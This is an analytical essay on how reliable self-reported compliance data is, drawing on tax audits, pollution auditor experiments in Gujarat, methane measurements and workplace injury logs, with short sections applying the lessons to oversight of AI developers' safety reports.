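*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) found that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it puts firms on its target list at random and removes them only after they pass an inspection. It is less certain how well such schemes describe real regulators. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results depend on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation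 of why firms comply despite small expected fines, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

A regulator that checks only suspect firms cannot tell how common false reports are. In the example with 1,000 reports, 30 of the 100 it checked are false. It would estimate 300 false reports in total if it assumed the rest were false at the same rate, or 30 if it assumed the rest were honest. The true number is 75, and most come from firms that look safe.

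A purely random sample would give an estimate of the number of false reports that is right on average, but it would include few of them. The regulator could instead check 40 risky-looking firms and 60 safe-looking ones, choosing at random within each group. It would expect to find 12 false reports in the first group and 3 in the second. Each firm checked represents 2.5 firms in the first group and 15 in the second, so the estimated total is 30 + 45, or 75 false reports. The regulator would catch twice as many false reports as with a purely random sample, and its estimate would still be right on average.

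*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods using IRS audits of tax returns from 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the largest predicted underpayments recovered tax well but gave badly biased estimates of overall misreporting. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. A method that weighted its results, much as in the example above, removed the bias and recovered similar amounts of tax, although its estimates varied more.

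The IRS has long run random audits alongside its targeted ones. It uses the random audits for much of its estimate that Americans paid 85% of the tax they owed voluntarily and on time in 2014–2016. But random audits are expensive and burden honest taxpayers, and the IRS has cut the sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 a year. GAO reports that officials expect the smaller sample to make the estimate less certain.

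A regulator that examined every frontier developer could randomly sample each developer's sessions and test results, but it would have to work much faster than the IRS. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest tax gap projection, for 2022, still draws on audits of returns from 2014–2016. Developers replace their models within months, so an error rate measured that slowly would describe models that nobody uses any more.

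## Experiments that varied who checks the reports

Regulators tend to inspect the firms they already suspect, so comparing inspected firms with the rest mixes the effect of inspection with the reasons for it. Several researchers avoided this problem by assigning auditors, inspections or warning letters at random. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

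### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures the plant's pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the plant no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

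The existing system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

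The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to private audits. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings would be repeated. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

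Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings in each group.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
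| Particulates: readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old rules and about 5% under the new rules. For particulates, the soot and dust from factory boilers, auditors under the old rules placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Repeat measurements placed 59% of plants over the limit, but also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure properly, even at a clean plant. Auditors assigned under the new rules still reported too many narrow passes, so the reform did not end false reporting.

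When choosing which old-rules plants to measure again, the colleges gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the 29% may not hold for all of Gujarat. But the reports filed over the two years don't depend on that choice, and they differ in the same direction. Assigned auditors were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found an 18-point gap, with the same firm reporting more violations at plants where it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The difference was therefore not simply due to more honest auditors joining the new scheme.

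About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that difference is about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre, which many plants far exceeded. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

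The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which may be because only they risked serious penalties if their reports were accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or an order to cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

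The reform also did little to get more plants to file audits. In 2010, 30% of plants under the new rules and 36% under the old ones filed no audit, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. But the drop in pollution was smaller among plants that filed reports than among all plants, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that especially dirty plants under the old rules avoided filing.

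### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and measure nothing. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. An assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip measurements if the fee didn't cover the work.

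The data offer weaker evidence on the separate effect of the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time, so another change at that moment could have caused the jump.

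When the colleges began to check plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately at those plants if the colleges had recently repeated one of their readings, even though the plants still chose and paid the auditors. Repeating measurements may therefore help even if nothing else changes, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Local politicians in Italy chose the auditors of their own municipalities until the national government introduced random assignment, in stages. Vannutelli used the staggered timing to compare municipalities and found that those with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, largely because they raised more tax. The result suggests that how auditors are assigned matters outside Indian pollution control too. But the government did not choose at random which municipalities changed first, and healthier budgets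 are only indirect evidence of more truthful audits.

Choosing an auditor and paying one are also different kinds of influence, since a regulator could select the auditor and still make the firm pay. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, designed a laboratory experiment to separate the two, with audits of suppliers' social responsibility in mind. They matched firms with auditors at random in two versions of their game and let the firm select its auditor in a third. They changed the groups between rounds so that familiarity would not distort the comparison, but this removed the long relationships that, they acknowledge, may lead real firms and auditors to return favours.

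### Norwegian importers: the same form, filled in by different people

An experiment in Norway compared self-reports with official inspections. Before 2007, the country's environmental agency hardly enforced its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods. It then identified about 2,000 firms that imported products such as electronics and toys from Asia, and randomly chose which to audit and how. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the agency's form and posted it back. In an on-site audit, an official visited the firm and filled in the same form.

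Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed the 420 self-audits and 114 on-site audits that the agency completed by 2010. Officials found at least one violation in 54% of on-site audits, but only 30% of self-audits revealed one. Since chance decided which firms got which audit, the true violation rates should have been about the same. The self-audits therefore revealed 44% fewer violators. (The paper's text gives 80%, which is how much higher the on-site rate was.)

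A firm that didn't understand the rules, or had avoided learning them, could have left violations off the form without lying. Telle acknowledged this possibility but described the gap as "evasive reporting". In the abstract of the published article, Telle (2013) used the more neutral "under-reporting". The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so the data cannot be used to test the prediction that firms admit small violations and hide large ones.

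The same figures can be read more favourably. If the on-site audits caught every violator, more than half of the violators in the self-audits supplied the evidence against themselves. Admitting a violation usually had mild consequences, because the agency normally began with a warning letter and a deadline for fixing the problem, whereas falsifying records could lead to prosecution. Theory predicts many truthful reports under those conditions.

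Self-audits also seem to have improved later behaviour. Among firms the agency had not audited the year before, 41% had a violation. The rate was 12 percentage points lower after a self-audit and 28 percentage points lower after an on-site audit. Filling in the form may have taught firms what the rules required. But most of the later audits were also self-audits, so some firms may only have learned which answers would pass.

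The agency also sent a random group of firms a letter announcing that it would audit more importers. The letter had no detectable effect. The agency found violations at 41% of the firms that received it and 33% of those that did not, but this difference could be chance and mostly disappears when firms of similar type and size are compared. Telle suggests that the letter may have had little effect because the agency tends to give warnings. If the first violation an inspector finds brings only a warning, a firm can wait until it is caught before complying, so a higher chance of detection adds little to the expected penalty. Inspections also remained rare, with about 50 on-site audits a year among 2,000 firms.

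### Danish taxpayers and the second record

Tax authorities can often check a report against information that an employer or a bank has already sent them. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied how much this matters, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest.

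The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so total evasion was small. Telle cites the study's figure of about 2.8% of the tax owed. The breakdown suggests that the total was low because most Danes had little opportunity to cheat, not because they are unusually honest.

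The authority chose whom to audit at random, but whose income third parties reported was not random, so this part of the study is not a pure experiment. People who run their own businesses report more of their income themselves and may differ from employees in other ways. An audit can also miss income that an employer and a worker have agreed to hide, because both records would then be false. Still, the pattern matches the American tax estimates, in which misreporting is also far more common where the authority has no second record.

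The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit with a probability of either 50% or 100%. Taxpayers who received a letter declared more of the income that only they could report. The letters had no effect on declarations of income that third parties had reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Being audited also made people report more the following year, by about 1% of income according to Telle.

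Telle calls the effects of the Danish letters surprisingly small, given how far they raised the chance of an audit. One possible reason is that a taxpayer who has hidden income well may expect auditors to miss it even if an audit is certain. Still, the Danish letters had an effect, unlike the Norwegian one. They gave each person a specific and very high probability of an audit, whereas the Norwegian letter said only that more firms would be audited. A general promise of closer supervision may give a firm little reason to change its reports.

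### When senders can stay silent

The Gujarat, Norwegian and Danish studies are mainly about false or missing answers to questions that firms or people had to answer. Much safety information is voluntary, and a firm can leave out a bad result without lying. In theory, unravelling prevents this if readers assume the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this prediction in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed.

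Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was left out. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to respond to silence. These expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much each sender withheld. Senders therefore stayed silent deliberately, because they correctly expected many receivers to be too trusting.

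Even a little trust in developers that publish nothing is enough to stop full disclosure. In the earlier example, the five tested AI developers had refusal rates from 90% down to 50%. If customers assume a rate of 65% for any developer that publishes nothing, instead of the worst case, the developers at 60% and 50% look better by staying silent, so only the other three publish. The two silent developers average 55%, ten points below what customers assume, although no published figure is false.

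Receivers in the experiment did become more sceptical when they received repeated feedback. People who read AI safety documents seldom get repeated, prompt feedback about what developers left out. A laboratory player can play many rounds in an hour, but a customer may wait months for an incident that reveals an omission, and such an incident may never happen.

### How far the results carry over to AI developers

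A frontier developer that selects its own third-party evaluator has the same kind of influence over it as a Gujarati plant had over its auditor under the old rules. Choosing a reputable evaluator may not remove the problem, since the same audit firms in Gujarat reported differently depending on who had hired them. But those firms sold a cheap service in a crowded market, and an organisation that evaluates only a few well-known AI companies has more to lose from one exposed failure. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have better reason to protect their reputations, but add that in recent US experience this was not enough to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

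Random assignment would also be harder to copy for AI. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year, and any of them could measure wastewater. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. For financial audits, where a newcomer must first learn the client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A regulator could do the same with AI evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

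Repeat measurement could be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's waste changes from day to day, so two accurate readings ten days apart will differ, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model and its safeguards. If Norvane reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons, a second team with that copy and the same requests should get nearly the same figure. No such test exists for Norvane's judgement that the overall risk is "low".

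The Danish result depends on records that reach the tax authority whether or not the taxpayer wants them to. Most records of a developer's internal use of its models are on its own computers. However, a developer has many employees who may know the truth, while a taxpayer who is paid in cash may be the only person who knows the total, so a company's false report is harder to keep secret if employees can safely speak to someone outside.

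Researchers could not repeat the Gujarat experiment on a dozen AI companies, because one unusual company could determine the result. They could instead randomly assign evaluators to the many individual tests and have a second team repeat a fraction of them. This would measure whether the choice of evaluator changes the reported results, but not whether developers then make their models safer. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were those that could have been closed if auditors reported accurately, and the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study began.

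## Pollution and injury reports compared with independent records

Randomized experiments are rare, so most evidence on self-reports comes from comparing them with records the reporting firm did not make. Researchers have checked pollution reports against air monitors, aircraft and satellites, and injury logs against insurance claims and medical records. The records can differ even if no one lied, because the firm may have misunderstood the rules or followed an inaccurate official formula.

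### Toxic releases and the digit test

Each year, certain US facilities must report the amounts of several hundred toxic chemicals they released into the air, water and soil. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. In an early review, GAO counted 581 listed chemicals and noted that facilities file the detailed form only for those they use above set thresholds. Facilities may estimate their releases instead of measuring them.

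*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. This mismatch suggests misreporting but doesn't prove it, because monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from businesses too small to report. If those other sources grew, the air near a plant could stay just as dirty even if the plant accurately reported a drop.

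Their second test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should therefore begin with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9. Steadily growing emissions, for example, spend longer at low first digits because they have to double to go from 100 tonnes to 200, but need to grow by only 11% to go from 900 to 1,000. People who invent figures usually don't reproduce this pattern.

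De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if low first digits were the most common in the monitors' readings, they should also be the most common in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggested that plants were reporting those two chemicals inaccurately.

The digit test can flag honest reports and miss false ones. If honest plants round their estimates to 50 or 500 pounds, too many figures will begin with 5. But if every plant reported half its true emissions, the figures would still pass, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount doesn't change the pattern. The test is better at finding invented or heavily rounded numbers than consistent understatement.

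Some errors in the inventory make firms look worse than they are. AMSA, an association of public sewerage agencies, compared the inventory with the agencies' own monitoring of industrial wastewater. It found that firms had reported acids as releases after using them to neutralise wastewater, when the EPA's rules required them to report zero. These firms gained nothing from the mistake, so they probably misunderstood the rules.

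The EPA has also visited facilities to check their calculations and their use of the thresholds, as it explains in *TRI Data Quality Reports*. The visits were voluntary and confidential. Confidentiality may have encouraged staff to speak openly about mistakes, but a plant that was hiding emissions could decline a visit.

### Monitors that miss the worst days

An accurate record can also mislead if whoever controls the instrument can choose when to measure. In September 2013, lane closures at the George Washington Bridge caused severe traffic jams in New Jersey. An air monitor on the roof of a nearby Jersey City firehouse was offline for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. An EPA investigation attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

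*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined whether that monitor also tended to miss other days when officials expected dirty air. State and local governments run such monitors and face costly requirements if their air breaks federal standards. They can forecast pollution, and the rules typically let each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days when it judges whether an area complies.

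The researchers used local air quality alerts as a sign of when officials expected high pollution. From 2007 to 2014, the firehouse monitor normally produced readings on 88% of scheduled days. On the days of Jersey City's 21 pollution alerts, that rate fell by 28 percentage points.

They then repeated the test for 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many monitors, some would have gaps on alert days by chance. To allow for this, the researchers assigned alerts to random dates, measured how often gaps coincided with those false alerts, and looked for monitors whose gaps coincided with real alerts unusually often. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within the same state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county was already breaking federal air standards, and so had more to lose from bad readings.

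Mu and colleagues estimated pollution on the days the suspicious monitors missed, using readings from nearby monitors and a pollution model that draws on satellite data. Both methods showed that very dirty days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones. At monitors without the suspicious pattern, missing days were no dirtier than recorded days.

EPA officials suggested that local staff were taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors missed the peaks they were supposedly being prepared to measure. Random breakdowns can't easily explain the pattern either. The study identifies suspicious monitors, but it doesn't show who switched one off or why.

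Cities can also cut pollution temporarily while it is being measured. Some US monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found significantly worse air on the days between readings. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the temporary improvement. The monitor readings were accurate, but they understated pollution on a typical day.

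Pollution reports may remain unreliable even when someone else controls the instruments. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a Chinese reform that moved control of air monitors from local governments to firms chosen by the central government. They found that the local governments then bought more from the firms assigned to monitor them, whose chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%. After a contract, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measurements did not change. In Gujarat, plants had influenced auditors by choosing and paying them. The Chinese local governments could do neither, but they could offer the monitoring firms other business.

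### Methane from oil and gas

Methane, the main component of natural gas, leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines. US companies have mostly calculated their leaks for official reports rather than measuring them. A company counts its equipment and multiplies by an emission factor, the assumed average emissions from one piece of equipment. For example, a company with 1,000 valves and a factor of 2 kilograms per valve per year reports 2,000 kilograms. If one valve sticks open and leaks another 50,000 kilograms, the company can follow the method correctly and still report 2,000, less than a twentieth of what it emitted.

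The EPA also compiles a national inventory, partly from company reports and partly from its own estimates. Most aircraft and satellite studies compare their measurements with this inventory. These comparisons can show that official totals are too low, but not that a particular company filed a false report.

In 2024, Evan Sherwin and colleagues published an analysis of nearly a million aerial measurements of US oil and gas sites. Emissions in the surveyed regions were about three times the government's estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024). Axios' *Methane emissions are triple government estimates* (2024) reported that the surveys covered 52% of onshore oil production and about 30% of gas production, and that fewer than 2% of well sites caused most of the well-site emissions. An average emission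 factor can easily miss emissions that come from so few sites. In the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, however, the team's estimates matched the EPA's or were lower, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*. The threefold figure comes from the original version of the study and is best treated as approximate, because the researchers have since issued a correction with new *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*.

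*Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. The team flew a methane sensor over 12 oil and gas regions between June and October 2023, measuring areas that produce 70% of US onshore oil and gas. After subtracting estimated emissions from farms, landfills and coal mines, they attributed 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year to oil and gas. The EPA's inventory gave 1.6 million tonnes for the same areas, about a fifth as much.

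The fivefold gap applies only to the measured areas, not to total US emissions. The EPA attributed another 6.1 million tonnes to the rest of the contiguous United States, which produces only 30% of the oil and gas. If that figure is right, the true total is 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the official 7.7 million. If the rest leaks at the same rate as the measured areas, the total is about 10.6 million tonnes, or 1.4 times the official figure. MacKay and colleagues suggest that the EPA's average factors may not suit every region. Part of the fivefold gap may therefore arise because the EPA assigned emissions to the wrong regions.

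The comparison has other weaknesses. The inventory covered 2020 and the flights took place in 2023, though MacKay and colleagues think emissions are unlikely to have changed enough to explain the gap. Each flight lasted about two hours in daytime, so the emissions it measured may not have been typical. But the results broadly agree with earlier measurements from the ground, other aircraft and satellites, so a faulty sensor is unlikely to explain the gap.

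MethaneSAT, a satellite owned by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, measured methane emissions in 45 regions around the world from May 2024 to June 2025. Emissions averaged 50% above official estimates and were four times the EPA's figure in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. Rob Jackson, a Stanford scientist who did not take part, said the results fit earlier research but noted that the team gave no uncertainty range for each region. In March 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked the eight largest Permian producers how they measure their emissions. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Recent satellite data show methane emissions four times higher than industry reports* describes the EPA's inventory as what companies report, though the EPA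 plays a part in compiling it.

### What the companies knew

*Seeing CH4 Clearly*, a report by the House Science Committee's majority staff, compared the methane emissions reported by three Permian oil and gas producers with leak surveys the companies had commissioned themselves. At one company, a single group of storage tanks was leaking fast enough to release, in three months, over 80% as much methane as the company had reported for all of its Permian production in 2020. The 42 leaking sites in that survey would together have released more than three times the reported amount. At the other two companies, the surveyed leaks would have equalled more than 40% and more than 80% of the reported total.

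These figures depend on how long the leaks lasted, which nobody knows. The staff assumed three months because companies had to survey their sites twice a year, so a leak that began at a random moment would last three months on average before the next survey. If the storage tanks leaked for only a week, their emissions equaled about 6% of the company's reported total instead of 80%. The survey took place in February 2021, after the year the report covered.

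Even so, the documents show what people inside the companies knew, which aircraft measurements cannot show. These producers had evidence of very large leaks but had based their filed figures on the EPA's prescribed method, so those figures could be both lawful and badly wrong.

The committee also found a producer that may have had an incentive not to look for leaks. A research team at the company had tested a better way to detect leaks and recommended adopting it, but listed as one risk that finding more leaks "could lead to more action, which could be costly". The company dropped the technology after 2017 and told the committee that managing the data was too complex. The committee's staff concluded that the company had preferred not to find too many leaks. This is an inference, but the research team's documents did not mention any problem with managing the data.

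### When operators' figures held up

In Norway, offshore operators calculate emissions for each source on each facility and publish the results. Foulds, Allen and colleagues used two aircraft to measure methane downwind of 21 facilities in 2019 (*Quantification and assessment of methane emissions from offshore oil and gas facilities*, 2022). Average measured emissions were 16% below what the operators had reported, a difference within the measurement error. They were 42% above the estimate for the same facilities in a global inventory, which was based on older and less detailed information.

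The operators knew about the study but did not know in advance when the larger aircraft would come. The researchers also used information from operators about what each facility was doing on the day of measurement, such as whether it was burning off gas. This makes the comparison fairer, because one day's emissions can differ greatly from the annual average, but it also means that part of the evidence came from the companies.

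A survey of gas platforms in the southern North Sea had a similar result. *Aircraft-based mass balance estimate of methane emissions from offshore gas facilities* found that inventories underestimated emissions, except for the one that used operators' reports on each facility. For the Dutch platforms, researchers measured about 123 kilograms of methane an hour, while operators had reported 193 for the same dates.

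| What researchers measured | What they compared it with | Measured emissions relative to the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed US regions, Sherwin and colleagues | US government estimate | About 3 times |
| 12 US regions, MacKay and colleagues | EPA inventory | About 5 times |
| 45 regions worldwide, MethaneSAT | Official inventories | 1.5 times on average |
| 21 Norwegian facilities, Foulds and colleagues | Operators' own reports | 0.84 times |
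| Dutch gas platforms | Operators' own reports | 0.64 times |

All of the large gaps in the table are between measurements and official inventories. Where researchers could compare measurements with operators' reports on individual facilities, the operators had reported more methane than the aircraft found. But those facilities were offshore platforms in two European countries, so the results don't show how honest American companies are. Emissions from a platform are also easier to account for than those from thousands of ageing wells.

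Worldwide, the emissions that oil and gas companies report look much too low. The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels scaled up the figures companies report to a United Nations partnership to cover all oil and gas production, and got 5 million tonnes a year. National governments' reports add up to 38 million tonnes, and the International Energy Agency estimates 77 million. False reporting may not explain the whole gap between the company total and the agency's estimate, because companies that volunteer for the partnership may be cleaner than others, and some leave out part of their operations.

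### What injury logs leave out

Most US employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, although many low-hazard industries are exempt. They must record an injury if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker off the job. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of around 200,000 workplaces for information from their logs and uses the answers to estimate national totals.

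Many official injury statistics depend on self-reports by employers, who in turn depend on reports by workers. An injury can go uncounted because the worker doesn't mention it, or because the employer decides it did not happen at work, classifies it as first aid, or logs it but leaves it off the survey.

*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) matched Michigan records from the official survey for 1999–2001 with four other sources, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61% of the cases that appeared in any of the sources. A capture-recapture analysis, which allows for cases missing from every source, raised the estimated share missed to 68%.

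Other researchers have produced different estimates. Leigh, Marcin and Miller (2004) estimated that the survey missed between 33% and 69% of all injuries in the country. The survey did not cover some groups, such as the self-employed, so part of that gap was unrelated to employers' honesty. Boden and Ozonoff (2008) matched the survey with compensation claims in six states and also concluded that it missed many injuries that caused lost work time.

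John Ruser (2008), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, argued that such estimates are sensitive to how researchers match records and what they assume about the overlap between sources, which are known weaknesses of capture-recapture. Compensation law and the logging rules also use different definitions, so an employer may be right to leave a compensated injury off the log. But even a high estimate can be too low, because some injuries are never reported to the employer or the insurer. The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the undercount, and the studies give no national figure that both accept.

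Timing explains some omissions. Nestoriak and Pierce (2009), also at the Bureau, compared the survey with compensation claims in Wisconsin and found that the survey was more likely to miss cases with late claims. An employer can complete the survey honestly in January and learn in March that a worker's wrist pain the previous autumn was a work-related illness.

These explanations are less plausible for severe injuries. Since 2015, employers under federal jurisdiction have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours if a worker is admitted to hospital or loses a limb or an eye. After the first year, OSHA estimated that employers might be failing to report half or more of these injuries. Some probably didn't know about the new requirement, but few could have thought an amputation was too minor to report.

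### Pressure to keep injuries off the log

For a 2009 report, GAO surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said they had faced pressure to provide less treatment than a patient needed so that the employer would not have to log the injury. Employers must log a cut that needs stitches, but not one that only needs a bandage, which counts as first aid. Employers told GAO about other reasons to keep injuries off the log, such as lower insurance costs and a better chance of winning contracts. Workers feared being disciplined or losing a bonus if they reported an injury.

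The survey is good evidence that deliberate under-recording happens, but it doesn't measure how many injuries go unrecorded, because practitioners could answer yes whether they had felt such pressure once in their career or felt it every week.

Bonuses for low injury rates are a plausible cause of underreporting. If a whole team loses a prize when one member reports an injury, an injured worker has a reason to keep quiet even if the employer never asks them to. In 2012, GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had a programme that rewarded low injury rates. It found only two studies that had examined whether incentive programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found a relationship. Several experts whom GAO interviewed still believed that rewards tied to injury rates discouraged reports. If reported injuries fall after a bonus begins, workers may be getting hurt less often or reporting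 fewer of their injuries, so the fall alone doesn't show whether the bonus discourages reporting.

Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 contractors at one large construction site in the United States with separate medical records from a shared insurance scheme. Contractors whose workers described a poor safety culture had left 81% of eligible injuries off their logs, compared with 47% for those with a good safety culture. The contractors all worked on the same site and followed the same rules, so differences in the law can't explain the gap. The contractors' own practices probably can, but the study doesn't show how many omissions were deliberate.

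Federal audits could in theory catch missing injuries. According to GAO's 2009 report, OSHA audited the records of about 250 workplaces a year out of roughly 130,000 in the high-hazard group it covered. At that rate, OSHA would audit each workplace about once every 500 years on average. Inspectors judged most of the logs they examined accurate, but they did not always interview workers, who might have known about injuries that left no paperwork. By the time inspectors arrived, the injuries could be two years old and the workers might have left.

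In 2009, OSHA began to inspect workplaces in dangerous industries that reported unusually few injuries. Like other targeted checks, these inspections could find false injury logs but could not show how common such logs were at other workplaces.

### Separating lies from mistakes

Matching two sets of records usually doesn't show why a case is missing from one of them. Rappin, Wuellner and Bonauto (2016) therefore contacted employers in Washington State who had left compensation claims off the official survey and asked them about specific claims. Some employers had misunderstood the logging rules or made data-entry errors. Others had left a case off because they didn't believe it was work-related, even though the worker was entitled to compensation. Some employers' explanations raised doubts about whether the injury belonged in the survey.

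These interviews are the most direct evidence of ignorance and ambiguous definitions, but they are weaker evidence about deceit, because an employer who had deliberately hidden an injury could say the omission was a clerical error. Patterns in the omissions are harder to dismiss as mistakes. Ordinary mistakes should occur about as often on clean days as on dirty ones, so gaps that coincide with pollution alerts, as in the study of air monitors, suggest that data were left out deliberately. Internal documents can be stronger evidence, because they show what a firm knew when it filed its report.

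If the official measurement method is at fault instead, companies that follow it correctly should all make similar errors, and changing the method should shrink the gap between reported and independent figures. This seems to have happened in Canada. MacKay and colleagues report that the gap between reported and measured methane emissions from oil and gas narrowed significantly after the government began using atmospheric measurements in its national inventory. Punishing companies for false reports would not have corrected the old method.

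Official figures can also overstate pollution. Foulds and colleagues cite measurements at offshore facilities in Mexico that were about a tenth of the figure in the national inventory. A country has little reason to exaggerate its own pollution, so an error that large probably came from bad estimates. Satellites have shown more generally that governments can miscount pollution, according to the Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026).

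### What the accurate reports had in common

The Norwegian and Dutch operators reported on particular facilities, using information about the equipment and how it was operating. The less accurate inventories applied averages to whole regions or used data from an earlier year. More detailed reports also give outsiders more to check. Researchers can measure emissions from an aircraft circling one platform and compare them with the reported figure, whereas a company's total for thousands of wells could include errors from any of them.

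Independent records similarly improved the count of workplace deaths. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines death certificates, compensation records, police reports, news stories and other sources instead of relying on employers' logs, so an employer can't easily keep a death out of the total by not reporting it. Experts dispute this count much less than the count of injuries. Deaths are also harder to hide and easier to define, so the use of several sources only partly explains the difference.

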